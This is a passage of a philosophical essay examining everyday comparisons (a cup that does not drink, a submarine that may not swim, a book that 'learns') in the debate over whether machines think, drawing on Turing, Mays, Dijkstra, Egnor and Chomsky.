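# Does a Cup Drink, Does a Submarine Swim? Everyday Comparisons in the Argument over Whether Machines Think

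## Can machines think, and what a comparison is asked to show

People who argue over whether a machine can think often compare the machine with some ordinary object. Water goes into a cup, as it goes into a person who drinks, but nobody says the cup drinks. A submarine crosses the sea, and English speakers hesitate to say it swims. An airplane crosses the sky without flapping its wings, and everybody says it flies. The comparisons look alike but lead to different answers about a computer that answers questions. Someone with the cup in mind will deny that the computer thinks, someone with the airplane in mind will see no reason to deny it, and someone who starts from the submarine may suspect that the whole question is about English verbs.

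The question of whether machines can think is much older than language models, the neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to converse and carry out tasks. Its best-known statement appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. The first page of that paper already contains the difficulty that these comparisons run into, which is deciding how much we can learn about what thinks from facts about what people call thinking.

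### Turing's first page

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" and the need to define "machine" and "think". He refused to base the definitions on the normal use of the words. He reasoned that if usage fixes what the words mean, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that usage also fixes the answer, and that a statistical survey "such as a Gallup poll" could therefore settle the question, which he called absurd.

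The argument is a reductio, which assumes a view to derive something unacceptable from it. Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, sets it out line by line and finds it valid, but he points out that Turing hardly defends the premise that a poll cannot answer such a question. Miłkowski defends it by observing that English speakers say the sun sets, yet nobody treats the phrase as evidence that the sun goes round the Earth. He also notes that some philosophers today use surveys to study concepts, and they might accept the step that Turing thought absurd.

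Asking a thousand people what "gold" means would give good evidence of the word's meaning, but asking them whether a ring in a locked drawer is gold would give no evidence about the ring. Turing's sentence combines the question of what the words mean with the question of whether machines can think, and a poll is absurd only as a way to answer the second. The distinction matters for the cup and the submarine because those comparisons start from facts about how words are used and end with a claim about a machine.

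Turing replaced the original question with one "closely related to it" and in less ambiguous words. He described a party game, the imitation game, played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place, and readers have argued ever since about which version Turing meant. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing’s Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four versions and takes the variation as a sign that Turing was conducting a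 thought experiment more than designing a laboratory protocol.

An article in The Spectator (1951) recommended Turing's substitute for the question because it depended less on the meaning of "a word in common use". Turing himself raised what he called a very strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could fail the game. He replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game satisfactorily. So success in the game is supposed to count in a machine's favour, but failure does not prove that the machine cannot think.

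Stevan Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, agrees with Turing that a poll on thinking would be a waste of time, but complains that Turing's own game becomes a poll if a machine succeeds by fooling enough interrogators enough of the time. Harnad would demand that nobody be able to tell the machine from a person over a lifetime. I think his complaint is only half right. Unlike a Gallup poll of opinions, the game counts mistakes, which the machine has to bring about by its answers. An interrogator who is certain that no machine could ever think still adds to the machine's score if he picks the wrong player.

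### Some terms, with examples that have nothing to do with minds

A *mental predicate* is a word or phrase that ascribes a state or act of mind, such as "thinks", "understands", "believes" or "is in pain". "Weighs two kilograms" is a non-mental predicate, and a kitchen scale can show whether it applies.

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it truly applies to; the extension of "bird" includes penguins. To extend a word is to begin applying it to new things, as happened with "computer". Turing's 1950 paper explains digital computers by comparing them with a "human computer", a person who calculates by fixed rules from a book, with plenty of paper. Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that "computer" meant only such people in Turing's 1936 paper, but that by 1950 Turing needed an adjective to say which sort he meant. As Rapaport puts it, the name of a species had become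 the name of a genus. Few people who hear the word "computer" now would think of a person first.

A *criterion* for a word is a ground for applying it that comes from the word's meaning. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives two examples. When a chemist first synthesized urea, his colleagues agreed that the product was urea because it had the right physical properties. In the second example, which the chapter credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a wine made in the wrong place would not be Château Latour even if it matched the real one molecule for molecule. The criterion for urea is its physical properties, but the criterion for Château Latour is partly where the wine is made, so examining the wine may not be enough to tell whether the name applies.

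A speaker uses a word *literally* when applying it in an established sense, and *metaphorically* when borrowing it to express a likeness. "The car burns petrol" is literal. "The car drinks petrol" is a metaphor, from which listeners understand that the tank empties fast but don't infer that the car was thirsty. A metaphor may become an established sense if enough people repeat it, as presumably happened with the "leg" of a table.

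A *verbal dispute* is a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently. In *Can Machines Think?*, one of the first published replies to Turing, the philosopher W. Mays imagines a gyroscopic vehicle halfway between a motor-car and a motorcycle. Two people who agree about its wheels, its engine and how it corners may still disagree about whether it is a car. Mays expected that in practice people would simply coin a new label for it, which would leave them nothing to disagree about.

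### The prediction

Nine pages after he dismissed the poll, Turing made two forecasts. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. (The Manchester computer of 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits.) He then called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in the next sentence predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

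Turing thinks it absurd to settle the question by asking what people say, so it is odd that he goes on to predict what they will say. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, interprets the prediction as Turing's own judgment that computers can think, expressed as a forecast about the public. Mays had already objected that if the state of English in the year 2000 were all that mattered, there would be no problem to discuss; what matters is how people use the words today. As he could not run a Gallup survey, he consulted the Oxford English Dictionary, which defined a machine by contrast with "a being having life, consciousness and will", so that a thinking machine is close to a contradiction in terms.

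Turing did not strictly contradict himself, because a person can forecast that everyone will say something without offering the forecast as a reason to believe it. Gonçalves and Miłkowski also find a purpose in the passage. Gonçalves treats the two forecasts as one, since the percentage expresses in round numbers what it would be like to live in a culture where talk of thinking machines is ordinary. He thinks Turing wanted to detach "thinking" from the human species, much as astronomers had detached "universe" from the Earth. Miłkowski calls this conceptual engineering, which means improving a concept instead of describing the one people have. On either reading, present usage is a poor guide because Turing meant to change it, and the change would show in future usage.

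Turing's other remarks fit this reading fairly well. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that a successful machine would not be a man but "another species of the thinking genus". In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he described his main problem as how to program a machine to imitate a brain or, "more briefly, if less accurately", to think. The words "less accurately" suggest that he did not believe the word "think" had already come to cover machines.

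The forecast mentions both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion", and these can change separately. If "thinks" only acquires a looser sense, a speaker in 2000 who says that machines think does not contradict a speaker in 1950 who denied it, just as someone who calls a laptop a computer does not contradict someone who said in 1930 that all computers were people. If the sense stays the same and people come to believe that machines satisfy it, the two speakers do contradict each other, and one of them is wrong. Mays was sure that Turing's definition would change only the meaning of the word. Even if the prediction came true, we could not tell from that alone which change had happened.

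Turing's prediction did not come true on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Turing Test*, records that at the century's end the programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the game, came nowhere near his standard. The entry also warns against blaming the test for the forecast, because the five minutes and the 70 per cent belong to the forecast and anyone may set them differently. Turing predicted changes in both the use of words and general educated opinion, and Rapaport, writing in January 2026, considers the two separately. He holds that the use of words has changed, now that ordinary people talk to language models every day and ask them for advice, but that general educated opinion has not yet done so. A later section discusses surveys of how people describe these systems, which give a more detailed picture.

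### The argument in steps

The cup, the submarine and the airplane all enter the debate through an argument of the same form:

1. A machine produces a result that people produce by thinking. It answers a question, say, or wins a game of chess.
2. Some other object produces a result that people or animals produce by a different act. A submarine gets across a stretch of water, as a swimmer does.
3. English speakers do (or do not) use the verb for that act when they talk about the object.
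4. So they should (or should not) say that the machine thinks.

The fourth step follows from the first three only with the added claim that the machine is related to thinking as the object is related to the other act. People who use the comparison seldom state that claim, let alone defend it. Without it, anyone who dislikes the conclusion can replace the submarine with an airplane and derive the opposite. The third step is also something a Gallup poll would establish. The comparison therefore relies on a poll about the word "swim" to show whether machines think, although Turing refused to settle that question with a poll about the word "think".

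People have drawn three conclusions from arguments of this form. The first is *no, it does not think*. The object produces the result without performing the act, so the result is not enough to establish the act. Mays argued this way in reply to Turing, who had written that a digital computer can mimic a human computer very closely. Mays answered that one might as well say that a pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from a paper roll, mimics a pianist, since mimicry is imitation on purpose and in both cases a person has put the instructions in. The conclusion holds for "mimic" if purpose is a criterion for that word. The parties disagree about whether "think" has a similar criterion, and the pianola comparison does not settle that question.

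The second conclusion is *yes, it does*. This comparison uses an object to which speakers apply the verb without hesitation, although it works quite differently from the animals the verb first described. An aeroplane, for example, flies with an engine and without feathers. If "think" resembles "fly" in this respect, a machine that reaches the right answers by its own means is thinking, even if those means differ from a person's. The argument has to show that the two verbs are alike in this way, and someone who takes thought to involve feeling has reason not to accept that.

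The third conclusion is that *the question is only about words*. Russell and Norvig ask whether machines can fly and whether they can swim. They report that most people say yes to the first and no to the second, and observe that neither answer makes any difference to the engineers who design airplanes and submarines or to the people who use them. English speakers have settled on a meaning for "swim" but have not yet had time to settle on one for "think". Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, calls both questions matters of "sociolinguistics" and credits the point to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whose remark about submarines has its own section below.

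To conclude that the dispute is only verbal is to make a substantial claim, that the people who say yes and the people who say no agree about everything except a word. That is plausible for submarines, because everyone knows how a submarine moves and no discovery about propellers would change anybody's mind about "swim". It is much less clear for thinking. Turing quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in a 1949 lecture refused to equate a machine with a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and who held that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes. Mays said that Turing and Jefferson were "speaking two different languages" and proposed the usual remedy for a verbal dispute, a new label: "robot", for a device that reproduces outward human activity without the inner life. Even if both men had accepted the label, they would still have had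 to find out whether a machine that wrote good sonnets was a robot in that sense.

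## The cup that is filled but does not drink

A woman drinks when she empties a glass of water, but the glass doesn't drink when she refills it, even though water goes into it. People who doubt that machines understand argue similarly that a machine can take in a question and give a suitable answer without understanding, even if the same exchange would satisfy us that a person had understood.

The cup example seems to have no known author and circulates informally. The closest published examples use other objects, such as flowing water that "solves" equations and a book that "learns". Unlike John Searle's simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet, the cup example involves real water.

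### From a cup to a robot that needs coolant

One way to find out what the cup lacks is to change the case a little at a time and ask at each step whether "drinks" has become literally true. The obvious candidates for the missing condition are taking the water in by its own act, swallowing it, and needing it, and the cup does none of these.

A dry kitchen sponge laid in a puddle draws water up into its narrow pores. Nobody has to pour, and the sponge's own structure explains why the water goes in, but the sponge is no worse off dry than wet. People do say that a sponge "drank up the spill", though they would accept "soaked up" as more exact.

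A fern, unlike a sponge, needs the water its roots take up, and wilts and dies without it. The mechanism is fairly similar to the sponge's, because evaporation from the leaves provides much of the pull that draws water up the stem. Yet people are far more willing to say that a fern drinks than that a sponge does. Dictionaries also record an extended sense of "drink", roughly "absorb", for plants and soil. If that sense is established, the fern literally drinks in that sense, but so does the soil in its pot, which needs nothing. Anyone who thinks the fern drinks in a way that the soil doesn't must be thinking of the fern's need for water.

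A hospital patient on a drip receives water she needs, but she isn't drinking, because she doesn't swallow it. A nurse can hang the bag under a "nil by mouth" sign without breaking the rule. Meeting a need for water is therefore not enough to count as drinking, even for a human being. The patient still isn't drinking if she opens the valve herself.

A baby with a bottle swallows and literally drinks, although someone else holds the bottle. A newborn sucks by reflex and has no idea what milk or water is. So if drinking requires an act of one's own, that act need not involve a decision. A physiologist who could trace every nerve signal behind it would have no reason to stop calling it drinking.

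When its sensor registers low coolant, a robot rolls to a basin, lowers a hose and pumps in water until its tank is full. It takes in the water by its own act, at least in the weak sense that applies to the baby, and the water meets something like a need, because the robot would overheat without it. Some people would seriously say that it drinks, others would say so as a joke, and others would insist that it merely refills itself.

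Other cases help separate the conditions. A wine taster who spits has taken the wine into his mouth by his own act but has not drunk it. A man on his sixth pint drinks it without needing it. Most frogs take up water by pressing a patch of skin on their underside against wet ground. They do this themselves and it meets a need, but they don't swallow. Biologists commonly say that frogs don't drink, but they also call this skin the "drink patch".

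| Case | Own act | Swallows | Meets a need | Does it literally drink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | no | no | no | no |
| Sponge | no | no | no | only in the sense "absorbs" |
| Plant root | doubtful | no | yes | only in the sense "absorbs" |
| Patient on a drip | no | no | yes | no |
| Patient who opens the valve | yes | no | yes | no |
| Wine taster who spits | yes | no | no | no |
| Man on his sixth pint | yes | yes | no | yes |
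| Baby with a bottle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frog on wet ground | yes | no | yes | usage divided |
| Robot that needs coolant | yes, in a modest sense | no | arguably | usage divided |

Of these conditions, swallowing best matches our use of the word "drink", while having a need is neither necessary nor sufficient. We couldn't have learned this from the cup, because it fails every condition. Someone who denies that the robot drinks has to give a reason, perhaps that it has no throat, that it never feels thirsty, or that overheating is a problem for its owner and not for the robot. These are different reasons, but all of them are equally true of the cup. The robot's case is like that of a machine that answers questions. The machine may well fail to understand, but anyone who says so needs to name what it lacks.

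### Water that solves equations

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a series of recorded lectures, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham compares computers to water. He starts from a definition he found in Wikipedia, that intelligence is the abilities by which one efficiently solves problems that require thought, and then asks his audience whether water is intelligent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians can solve them exactly only in simple cases. Water running over rough ground always moves as the equations require, so in one sense it solves them all the time. People Abraham has asked say that water has no intelligence whatsoever. He concludes that solving problems in the way water does is not intelligence, and that a computer that solves problems has not shown any either.

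One of his listeners objected that the equations only describe how the water flows and are not a problem it has solved. Abraham answered that a solution to a differential equation is a function that satisfies it, and that the flow is such a function. Other people had told him that water can solve only one kind of problem. He replied that water flows over endlessly many surfaces and from endlessly many starting conditions, so it solves many problems, although all of them concern flow.

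The listener's objection is better than Abraham allows, but an example from engineering shows why he resists it. A ship designer may tow a model hull through a tank and measure the drag instead of calculating it. The water behaves as the equations require, and the designer gets a number she could not have worked out on paper. We would say that the designer, rather than the water, found the drag, because only she had a question, chose a method and read the result as an answer.

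Abraham makes a similar point about what water lacks. He thinks that solving a problem means choosing the tool for solving it, and he calls this choice "judgment". In his view, a computer that solves quadratic equations only carries out what its programmer worked out, much as an arrow doesn't know how to fly and the archer supplies the ability. He adds that the choice must be conscious and not determined in advance. When a listener asked whether people would lack intelligence too if human thought were deterministic, he agreed that by his definition they would, though he believes human thought is not deterministic.

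If a machine were to compare several methods and pick the best one, Abraham would still deny it intelligence, because the picking would follow from its construction. The water example works well against the Wikipedia definition, but his case against the machine depends on his claims that intelligence requires an undetermined choice and a conscious one. A person can agree with everything he says about water and reject both claims. We also still say that a baby drinks from a bottle after learning that a reflex drives the sucking, so a mechanical explanation does not always make a verb wrong. Whether "thinks" is like "drinks" in this respect is part of what people disagree about.

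In an earlier lecture of the series, Abraham insists that a machine's intelligence is absent rather than low, because the concept does not apply. He compares this to a person blind from birth, who does not see black but does not see at all, and to a point, which has no length rather than a length of zero. The same could be said of the cup, which does not drink even slowly or in tiny amounts. The example of the point is less secure than he supposes, since mathematicians who study the sizes of sets routinely assign a single point the length zero. Sometimes it is a matter of convenience whether we say that a concept applies to degree zero or does not apply. The claim that "intelligent" does not apply to machines at all still needs an argument, and the example of the blind man does not provide one, because we know that he doesn't see before we choose either description.

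In *Free Will and Choice*, another lecture series, Abraham extends the treatment to simpler verbs. He denies that a computer which returns 3 for 1+2 has added anything. He says it has moved electrons, and the people who built it and use it take the result as a sum. He also says that a machine "learns" only on our interpretation of its inputs and outputs. Most English speakers, however, are content to say that a pocket calculator adds, and the harder question is what follows if it does. At a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991, Larry Hauser asked why his calculator was not then a thinking thing, and William Rapaport responded with a comment titled "Because Mere Calculating Isn't Thinking". *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) contains the exchange and Hauser's reply, which concerns the sense of the word "thinking". Their debate starts from a verb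 that people already apply to the machine, so it cannot proceed like the cup argument, which starts from a verb that nobody applies to a cup.

### A book that learns

The closest written parallel to the cup argument is *Can machines really learn?*, which the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor published in Mind Matters in September 2018. He imagines a teacher who writes a mathematics reference book and leaves the only copy on a classroom table. Students consult the chapters they have trouble with, and the binding cracks where they open it most. After a while the book falls open at multiplication or calculus, where the next student probably wants to look, so it has become more useful without anyone intending it.

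Egnor then adds details that make the book more like a computer. The teacher can crack the binding on purpose at chapters he wants the class to read, which corresponds to programming. He can also ask the bookbinder to use less glue, so that the binding cracks after fewer openings. (Engineers make a comparable adjustment to the learning rate, which sets how much each training example changes a system.) Egnor says machine learning on computers works "on the same principles", because repeated use reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others.

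Egnor says that the book has learned which topics give students trouble, but only metaphorically, as new sneakers "learn" to fit our feet. He argues that only things with minds can learn and books have no minds, so the reader learns, using the book as a tool. He draws the same conclusion about computers.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected that the book is nothing like a computer: "A book with a cracked binding isn't even close." Egnor quotes the objection in his answer, Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, which argues that they cannot, despite its title. Shallit said a computer must be able to carry out basic operations such as comparisons and conditional branching, in which the machine's next step depends on the result of a test. Some people, he added, would also require it to be able to simulate a Turing machine, the idealized device that can carry out any step-by-step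 computation.

Egnor replied that he had offered an analogy, and that the simplicity of the book was his point. He argued that if a device as crude as a book can "learn" metaphorically, then a computer's learning may be metaphorical too, and the complexity of computation makes that harder to see. He also gave the example of his childhood baseball glove, which he oiled and wore to bed until it took the shape of his hand. He said that the glove changed, but he was the one who learned to play baseball.

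Shallit's reply, at least in the part that Egnor quotes, does not show that computers learn. A pocket calculator can compare two numbers, but if it still works exactly as it did when it left the factory, it has learned nothing. However, the book would need comparison and branching to do some of the things that learning programs do. Suppose a student looking for fractions opens the book at calculus by mistake. The binding still cracks at calculus, because nothing in the book registers whether the page helped. When engineers train a program to recognize spam, the training procedure compares the program's verdict on each message with the right answer and, after an error, changes the program to make that error less likely. A successful filter will then sort new messages, whereas the book cannot fall open at a chapter that students need but have never consulted.

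These differences undermine Egnor's claim that the principle is the same in both cases, and without that claim the book has no bearing on the computer. Egnor repeats the claim in his reply to Shallit but does not defend it against the differences Shallit had named. The differences do not, however, prove that the filter learns in the sense that a child does.

Egnor also argues, without using the book example, that only things with minds can learn, that computers have no minds, and that computers therefore do not learn. The argument is valid, but anyone who thinks some machines might have minds will reject the second premise, and anyone who defines learning as improvement through experience will reject the first. Mind Matters belongs to a centre that asks readers to support its work on AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so many of its readers presumably accept both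 premises already. The parable is a problem for anyone who defines learning as *any* change through use that makes a thing more useful, because by that definition the book and the glove both learn. A better definition might mention the correction of errors or success with new cases.

### What the cup establishes

The examples of the book, the stream and the cup all show that the same result need not come from the same act. The cup is therefore a fair reply to anyone who argues that a machine understands simply because it gives the answer an understanding person would give.

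If a right answer can occur without understanding, this machine may or may not understand the answers it gives, and the claim that it does not needs further argument. An actor who weeps on stage shows that people can cry without grieving, but he gives us no reason to doubt the grief of a widow weeping in the audience.

The comparison also relies on describing the result in little detail. The woman and the cup share a result only if we describe it as water having got inside something. If we add that the water passed down a throat and into a gut, the description no longer fits the cup. "A question goes in and an answer comes out" leaves out detail in the same way, since it fits both a pupil who works out a problem and an answering machine that plays every caller the same recorded sentence. The answering machine is more like the cup than most computers are, because its reply is the same whatever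 the caller asks and contains only what somebody put there.

### The objection from passivity

The main weakness of the cup argument is that a cup is passive. How much water goes in depends on the person pouring and on gravity, and the cup only holds it. What the cup is made of hardly matters, since steel and clay cups fill alike. A computer, by contrast, goes through many intermediate states between a question and its answer. These states vary with the question, and altering them changes the answer. This process may not amount to understanding, but a cup has nothing like it, so the comparison cannot help anyone decide whether it does.

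Egnor would reply that the extra machinery is only more of the same, and Abraham has a better version of that reply. In his lecture on water, he points out that the electrons in an ordinary rock follow equations far too complicated for any physicist to solve, yet nobody credits the rock with intelligence. He seems right that inner complexity is not enough, so a computer need not understand just because a lot is going on inside it. But the objection from passivity concerns a more specific property, inner organization that relates to the task. Asking a rock a question does not change its electrons in any way that anyone could use to find the answer. A gullet is not more complicated than a rock, but it matters to drinking because its parts are arranged to move water from the mouth to the stomach.

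A passage on Jewish law in Scribe Quarterly (2025) contains a comparison much like the cup, and treats it more carefully than most. Whipping a self-driving car for "murdering" a pedestrian would be as absurd, according to the passage, as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. Neither has legal obligations or free will, so liability for what the car does stays with the person who used it as an agent. The passage also considers whether a machine might instead be like an animal, whose owner is more or less responsible depending on how the animal typically behaves. Unlike a courtyard, a car has typical behavior, but the comparison still holds for assigning guilt, because the stated conditions for guilt are obligation and free will, and the ability to steer gives the car neither.

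### Why "understands" is harder than "drinks"

The courtyard comparison works because the passage states its criteria. The criteria for drinking are nearly as clear, although people rarely need to state them. If two people disagree about whether the coolant robot drinks, they can watch it, weigh the basin before and after, and take the hose apart. Any remaining dispute would be about the word, and they could settle it by saying "refills" instead.

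People who disagree about whether a machine understands often disagree about what would count as evidence. In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test in which a machine reads "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full" and has to say what was full. If "full" is changed to "empty", the right answer changes from the cup to the bottle, and working this out requires knowing something about pouring. Genetic Literacy Project's *What does it mean for AI to ‘understand’?* (2022) describes this as perhaps the best way to assess machine understanding. The Conversation's *We don’t want AI that can understand us* uses a looser criterion, finding "a solid sense" in which people already say that the voice assistants Siri and Cortana understand them. Presumably the assistant only has to act suitably on what its user says.

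Abraham would accept neither criterion. In his lectures on free will, he says that understanding enables a person to answer properly, but that answering properly does not show that the person understands, as with students who cram for an examination. This is a good example, but teachers do catch crammers, usually by setting a problem that the notes didn't cover. Abraham's own criterion is an inner state that no such problem could reveal for certain, because he holds that only the subject has direct access to it.

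If he is right, the machine differs from the cup in a way that weakens the comparison. Anyone can see that a cup has no throat and does nothing, but on Abraham's view nobody can look into a machine and see that it lacks understanding. He allows that a computer could have a soul, and denies that it has one because he sees no reason to think it does. That may be sensible, but it is a judgment about where the burden of proof lies, and nobody needs such a judgment to know that a cup doesn't drink.

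## The submarine that moves through water but may not swim

English speakers readily say that a cup doesn't drink, but they hesitate over whether a submarine swims. Unlike a cup, which is passive, a submarine drives itself through the water, changes depth, steers round rocks and arrives where a swimmer with enough stamina would. Writers who compare computers with submarines usually credit Edsger Dijkstra, and many misquote him.

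### What Dijkstra said in Austin

Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who had just moved to the University of Texas, gave the keynote address at a regional computing conference in Austin in November 1984. The address, *The threats to computing science* (1984), is number 898 in the series of manuscripts he labelled with his initials, EWD. It begins by observing that a reader can usually tell at a glance which country a computing paper comes from, although computing scientists everywhere write in English, attend the same meetings and use the same few machines. Dijkstra thought that each society had shaped the discipline to its own wishes because computing scientists were too unsure of their subject to resist.

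Dijkstra blamed the founders for some of this uncertainty. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the earliest computers, had speculated about computers and the brain in analogies "sufficiently wild to be worthy of a medieval thinker". Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra considered "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Dijkstra wrote that "we now know" this, but gave no argument for it. He then turned to the next source of confusion, that early computers had served mainly numerical mathematicians.

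People often quote Dijkstra as saying that the question of whether machines think is "no more interesting than" the one about submarines, as Aalok Thakkar does in *Can Submarines Swim?*, an essay for Ashoka University. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, which criticizes the comparison, quotes another common version, in which the one question is "like" the other. Both versions change what Dijkstra said in Austin, which was about relevance. A question is relevant or irrelevant to some purpose, so a programmer fascinated by whether machines think could still agree with him, but she could hardly agree that the question is uninteresting. The version with "like" leaves out how the two questions are alike, so readers have had to guess, and their guesses differ.

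The rest of the address makes the purpose fairly clear. Dijkstra regarded the computer as "a handy device for implementing any thinkable mechanism", and he thought the central problem of computing science was how to think of mechanisms without getting lost in complications of our own making. Knowing whether a payroll program thinks doesn't help anyone show that it pays every employee the right amount, just as knowing whether a hull swims doesn't help a naval engineer.

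### Irrelevant, verbal, or answered with a no

Readers have found at least three claims in Dijkstra's sentence: that the question of whether machines think has no bearing on computing science, that it is only about words, and that its answer is no. The address supports the first, since Dijkstra lists Turing's question there among the things that distracted a young discipline from its work.

Norvig credits Dijkstra with the view that Turing's question is only about words, but Dijkstra does not discuss what "swim" or "think" means in the address. A question can also be irrelevant without being about words. Whether anything lives under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa is irrelevant to building a bridge, but it is still a question of fact. Dijkstra did choose an example in which only a word seems to be in doubt, so a natural guess, though only a guess, is that he thought Turing's question irrelevant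 *because* it was about words.

Thakkar thinks a submarine does not swim. A fish swims by undulating with muscle and bone, he writes, whereas a submarine gets through the water without doing anything like swimming. Similarly, he argues, a computer produces answers without understanding, because it manipulates symbols according to their shapes and positions, whatever they mean. His argument depends on the difference between swimming and merely getting across, so it makes the submarine question relevant. Dijkstra probably did not mean this, since he used the question as his model of an irrelevant one. Thakkar is closer to Dijkstra in his main criticism, which is of describing the brain as a computer, since Dijkstra's complaint about von Neumann concerns analogies of that kind.

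Dijkstra's 1988 lecture *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* supports the answer no better than his submarine remark of four years earlier. He argued that people cope with new things by stretching old words to fit them, which works while change is gradual but fails with a "radical novelty". He thought the computer was a radical novelty for two reasons. First, a programmer has to keep control of processes whose largest and smallest parts differ by a factor of about 10⁹, as half an hour differs from a microsecond. Second, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, whereas pressing a pencil slightly harder only makes the line slightly thicker. Dijkstra complained of hearing about programs "wanting things, knowing things, expecting things, believing things", and he suggested that computing departments fine undergraduates a quarter, graduate students two quarters and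 faculty five dollars for such talk.

His reasons for the fines, however, concerned how programmers reason about programs and had little to do with whether programs have minds. One was that people are used to small causes having small effects, both in themselves and in objects like pencils, and will wrongly expect the same of a program they picture as a person. The other was that people act in time, so a programmer who pictures a program as a person will follow what it does step by step, one run after another. Dijkstra wanted programmers to ignore the runs and prove things from the program's text, which covers every possible run at once.

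He illustrated the advantage with a puzzle about an 8-by-8 board with two opposite corners removed. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each domino covers one black square and one white, and the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Someone who imagines laying the dominoes one at a time may never notice this. The ban on saying that a program "believes" something is a rule against a wasteful way of reasoning, and a person could follow it without having any view on whether machines have minds.

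Another passage in the lecture is evidence that Dijkstra did not mean to belittle the machine. The mathematician Herbert Robbins had said that nobody will ever run 100 metres in five seconds, however much anyone spends on training, and that the human mind is at a similar limit in mathematics. Dijkstra replied that someone who wants to get from A to B fast may have alternatives to running. He accused Robbins of defining the problem away by counting only the traditional use of the brain as "doing mathematics". Someone who says that a submarine *merely* moves through water restricts the word "swim" in much the same way.

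Dijkstra himself hoped that symbolic calculation would become an alternative to human reasoning, and he pointed out that "alternatives are allowed to be better". He found the effort to make machines mimic the human mind "rather silly" and said he would rather have them mimic something better. For an engineer with that attitude it is no defect in a submarine that it doesn't swim, and it would be no achievement if it did. (He also held that reasoning by analogy was a mark of medieval stagnation, which makes it a little odd that his most famous remark about thinking machines is an analogy.)

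### Chomsky and the decision about usage

In *on subs and witticism*, a message sent to a mailing list in August 2002, shortly after Dijkstra's death, palma (2002) suggested that the comparison may have been the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea, but cited no text or date. Nintil quotes a sentence from Smithsonian Magazine that also attributes a submarine comparison to Chomsky, in which a submarine is no less of an achievement because it can't do the backstroke. Among dated texts, Dijkstra's address is eight years older than the 1992 essay in which Chomsky mentions submarines. The dates suggest that Dijkstra thought of it first, but Chomsky may have used the example earlier, perhaps in a lecture.

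In that essay, Chomsky's *Explaining Language Use* (1992), the submarine appears in a discussion of what brain science can show about human action. Chomsky holds that people play chess, refer to cats and understand what others say, but that their brains and computer programs do not, although studying the brain may well help explain how people do these things. He writes that English speakers could decide to change their usage, as they have done in saying that airplanes fly and that submarines "set sail (but do not swim)", but that "nothing of substance is at stake".

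Chomsky says that, as people now use the words, a program doesn't play chess. But he says the same about a grandmaster's brain, so this passage doesn't support the claim that computers lack something that brains have.

A blunter statement of the view appears on Quotewise, a collection of quotations that attributes it to Chomsky without saying where he wrote it. The passage compares the question of whether a computer is playing chess, doing long division or translating Chinese to the question of whether robots can murder or airplanes can fly. It adds the question of whether people can fly, since an Olympic long jumper's "flight" is only about a tenth as long as the champion chicken's. It describes these as "questions of decision, not fact", the decision being whether to extend ordinary usage metaphorically.

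The reasoning behind this seems to go as follows:

1. Two people can agree about everything that happens when an athlete jumps: how high, how far, and for how long she is off the ground.
2. One of them may call it flying and the other may refuse to.
3. Nothing that either could discover about the jump would show the other to be mistaken.
4. So they differ only over whether to extend the word "fly".
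5. The question of whether a computer plays chess, or thinks, is of the same kind.

The fifth step needs support from outside the example, and the cases in the quoted passage may not all be alike. If a man loses to a chess program and insists that it wasn't playing chess, he has still lost, and little else depends on what he calls it. Murder is different because it usually requires an intention, and a jury that asks whether a defendant meant to kill is not choosing how to use a word. A legislature could change the law to count a killing by a robot as murder, but people could still ask whether the robot had meant to kill.

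Chomsky's reason for treating "think" like "fly" comes from a dispute with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam holds that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism about meaning. In his best-known example, "water" refers to H₂O even when people who know no chemistry use the word, so they would be wrong to call a different liquid "water", even if it looked and tasted the same.

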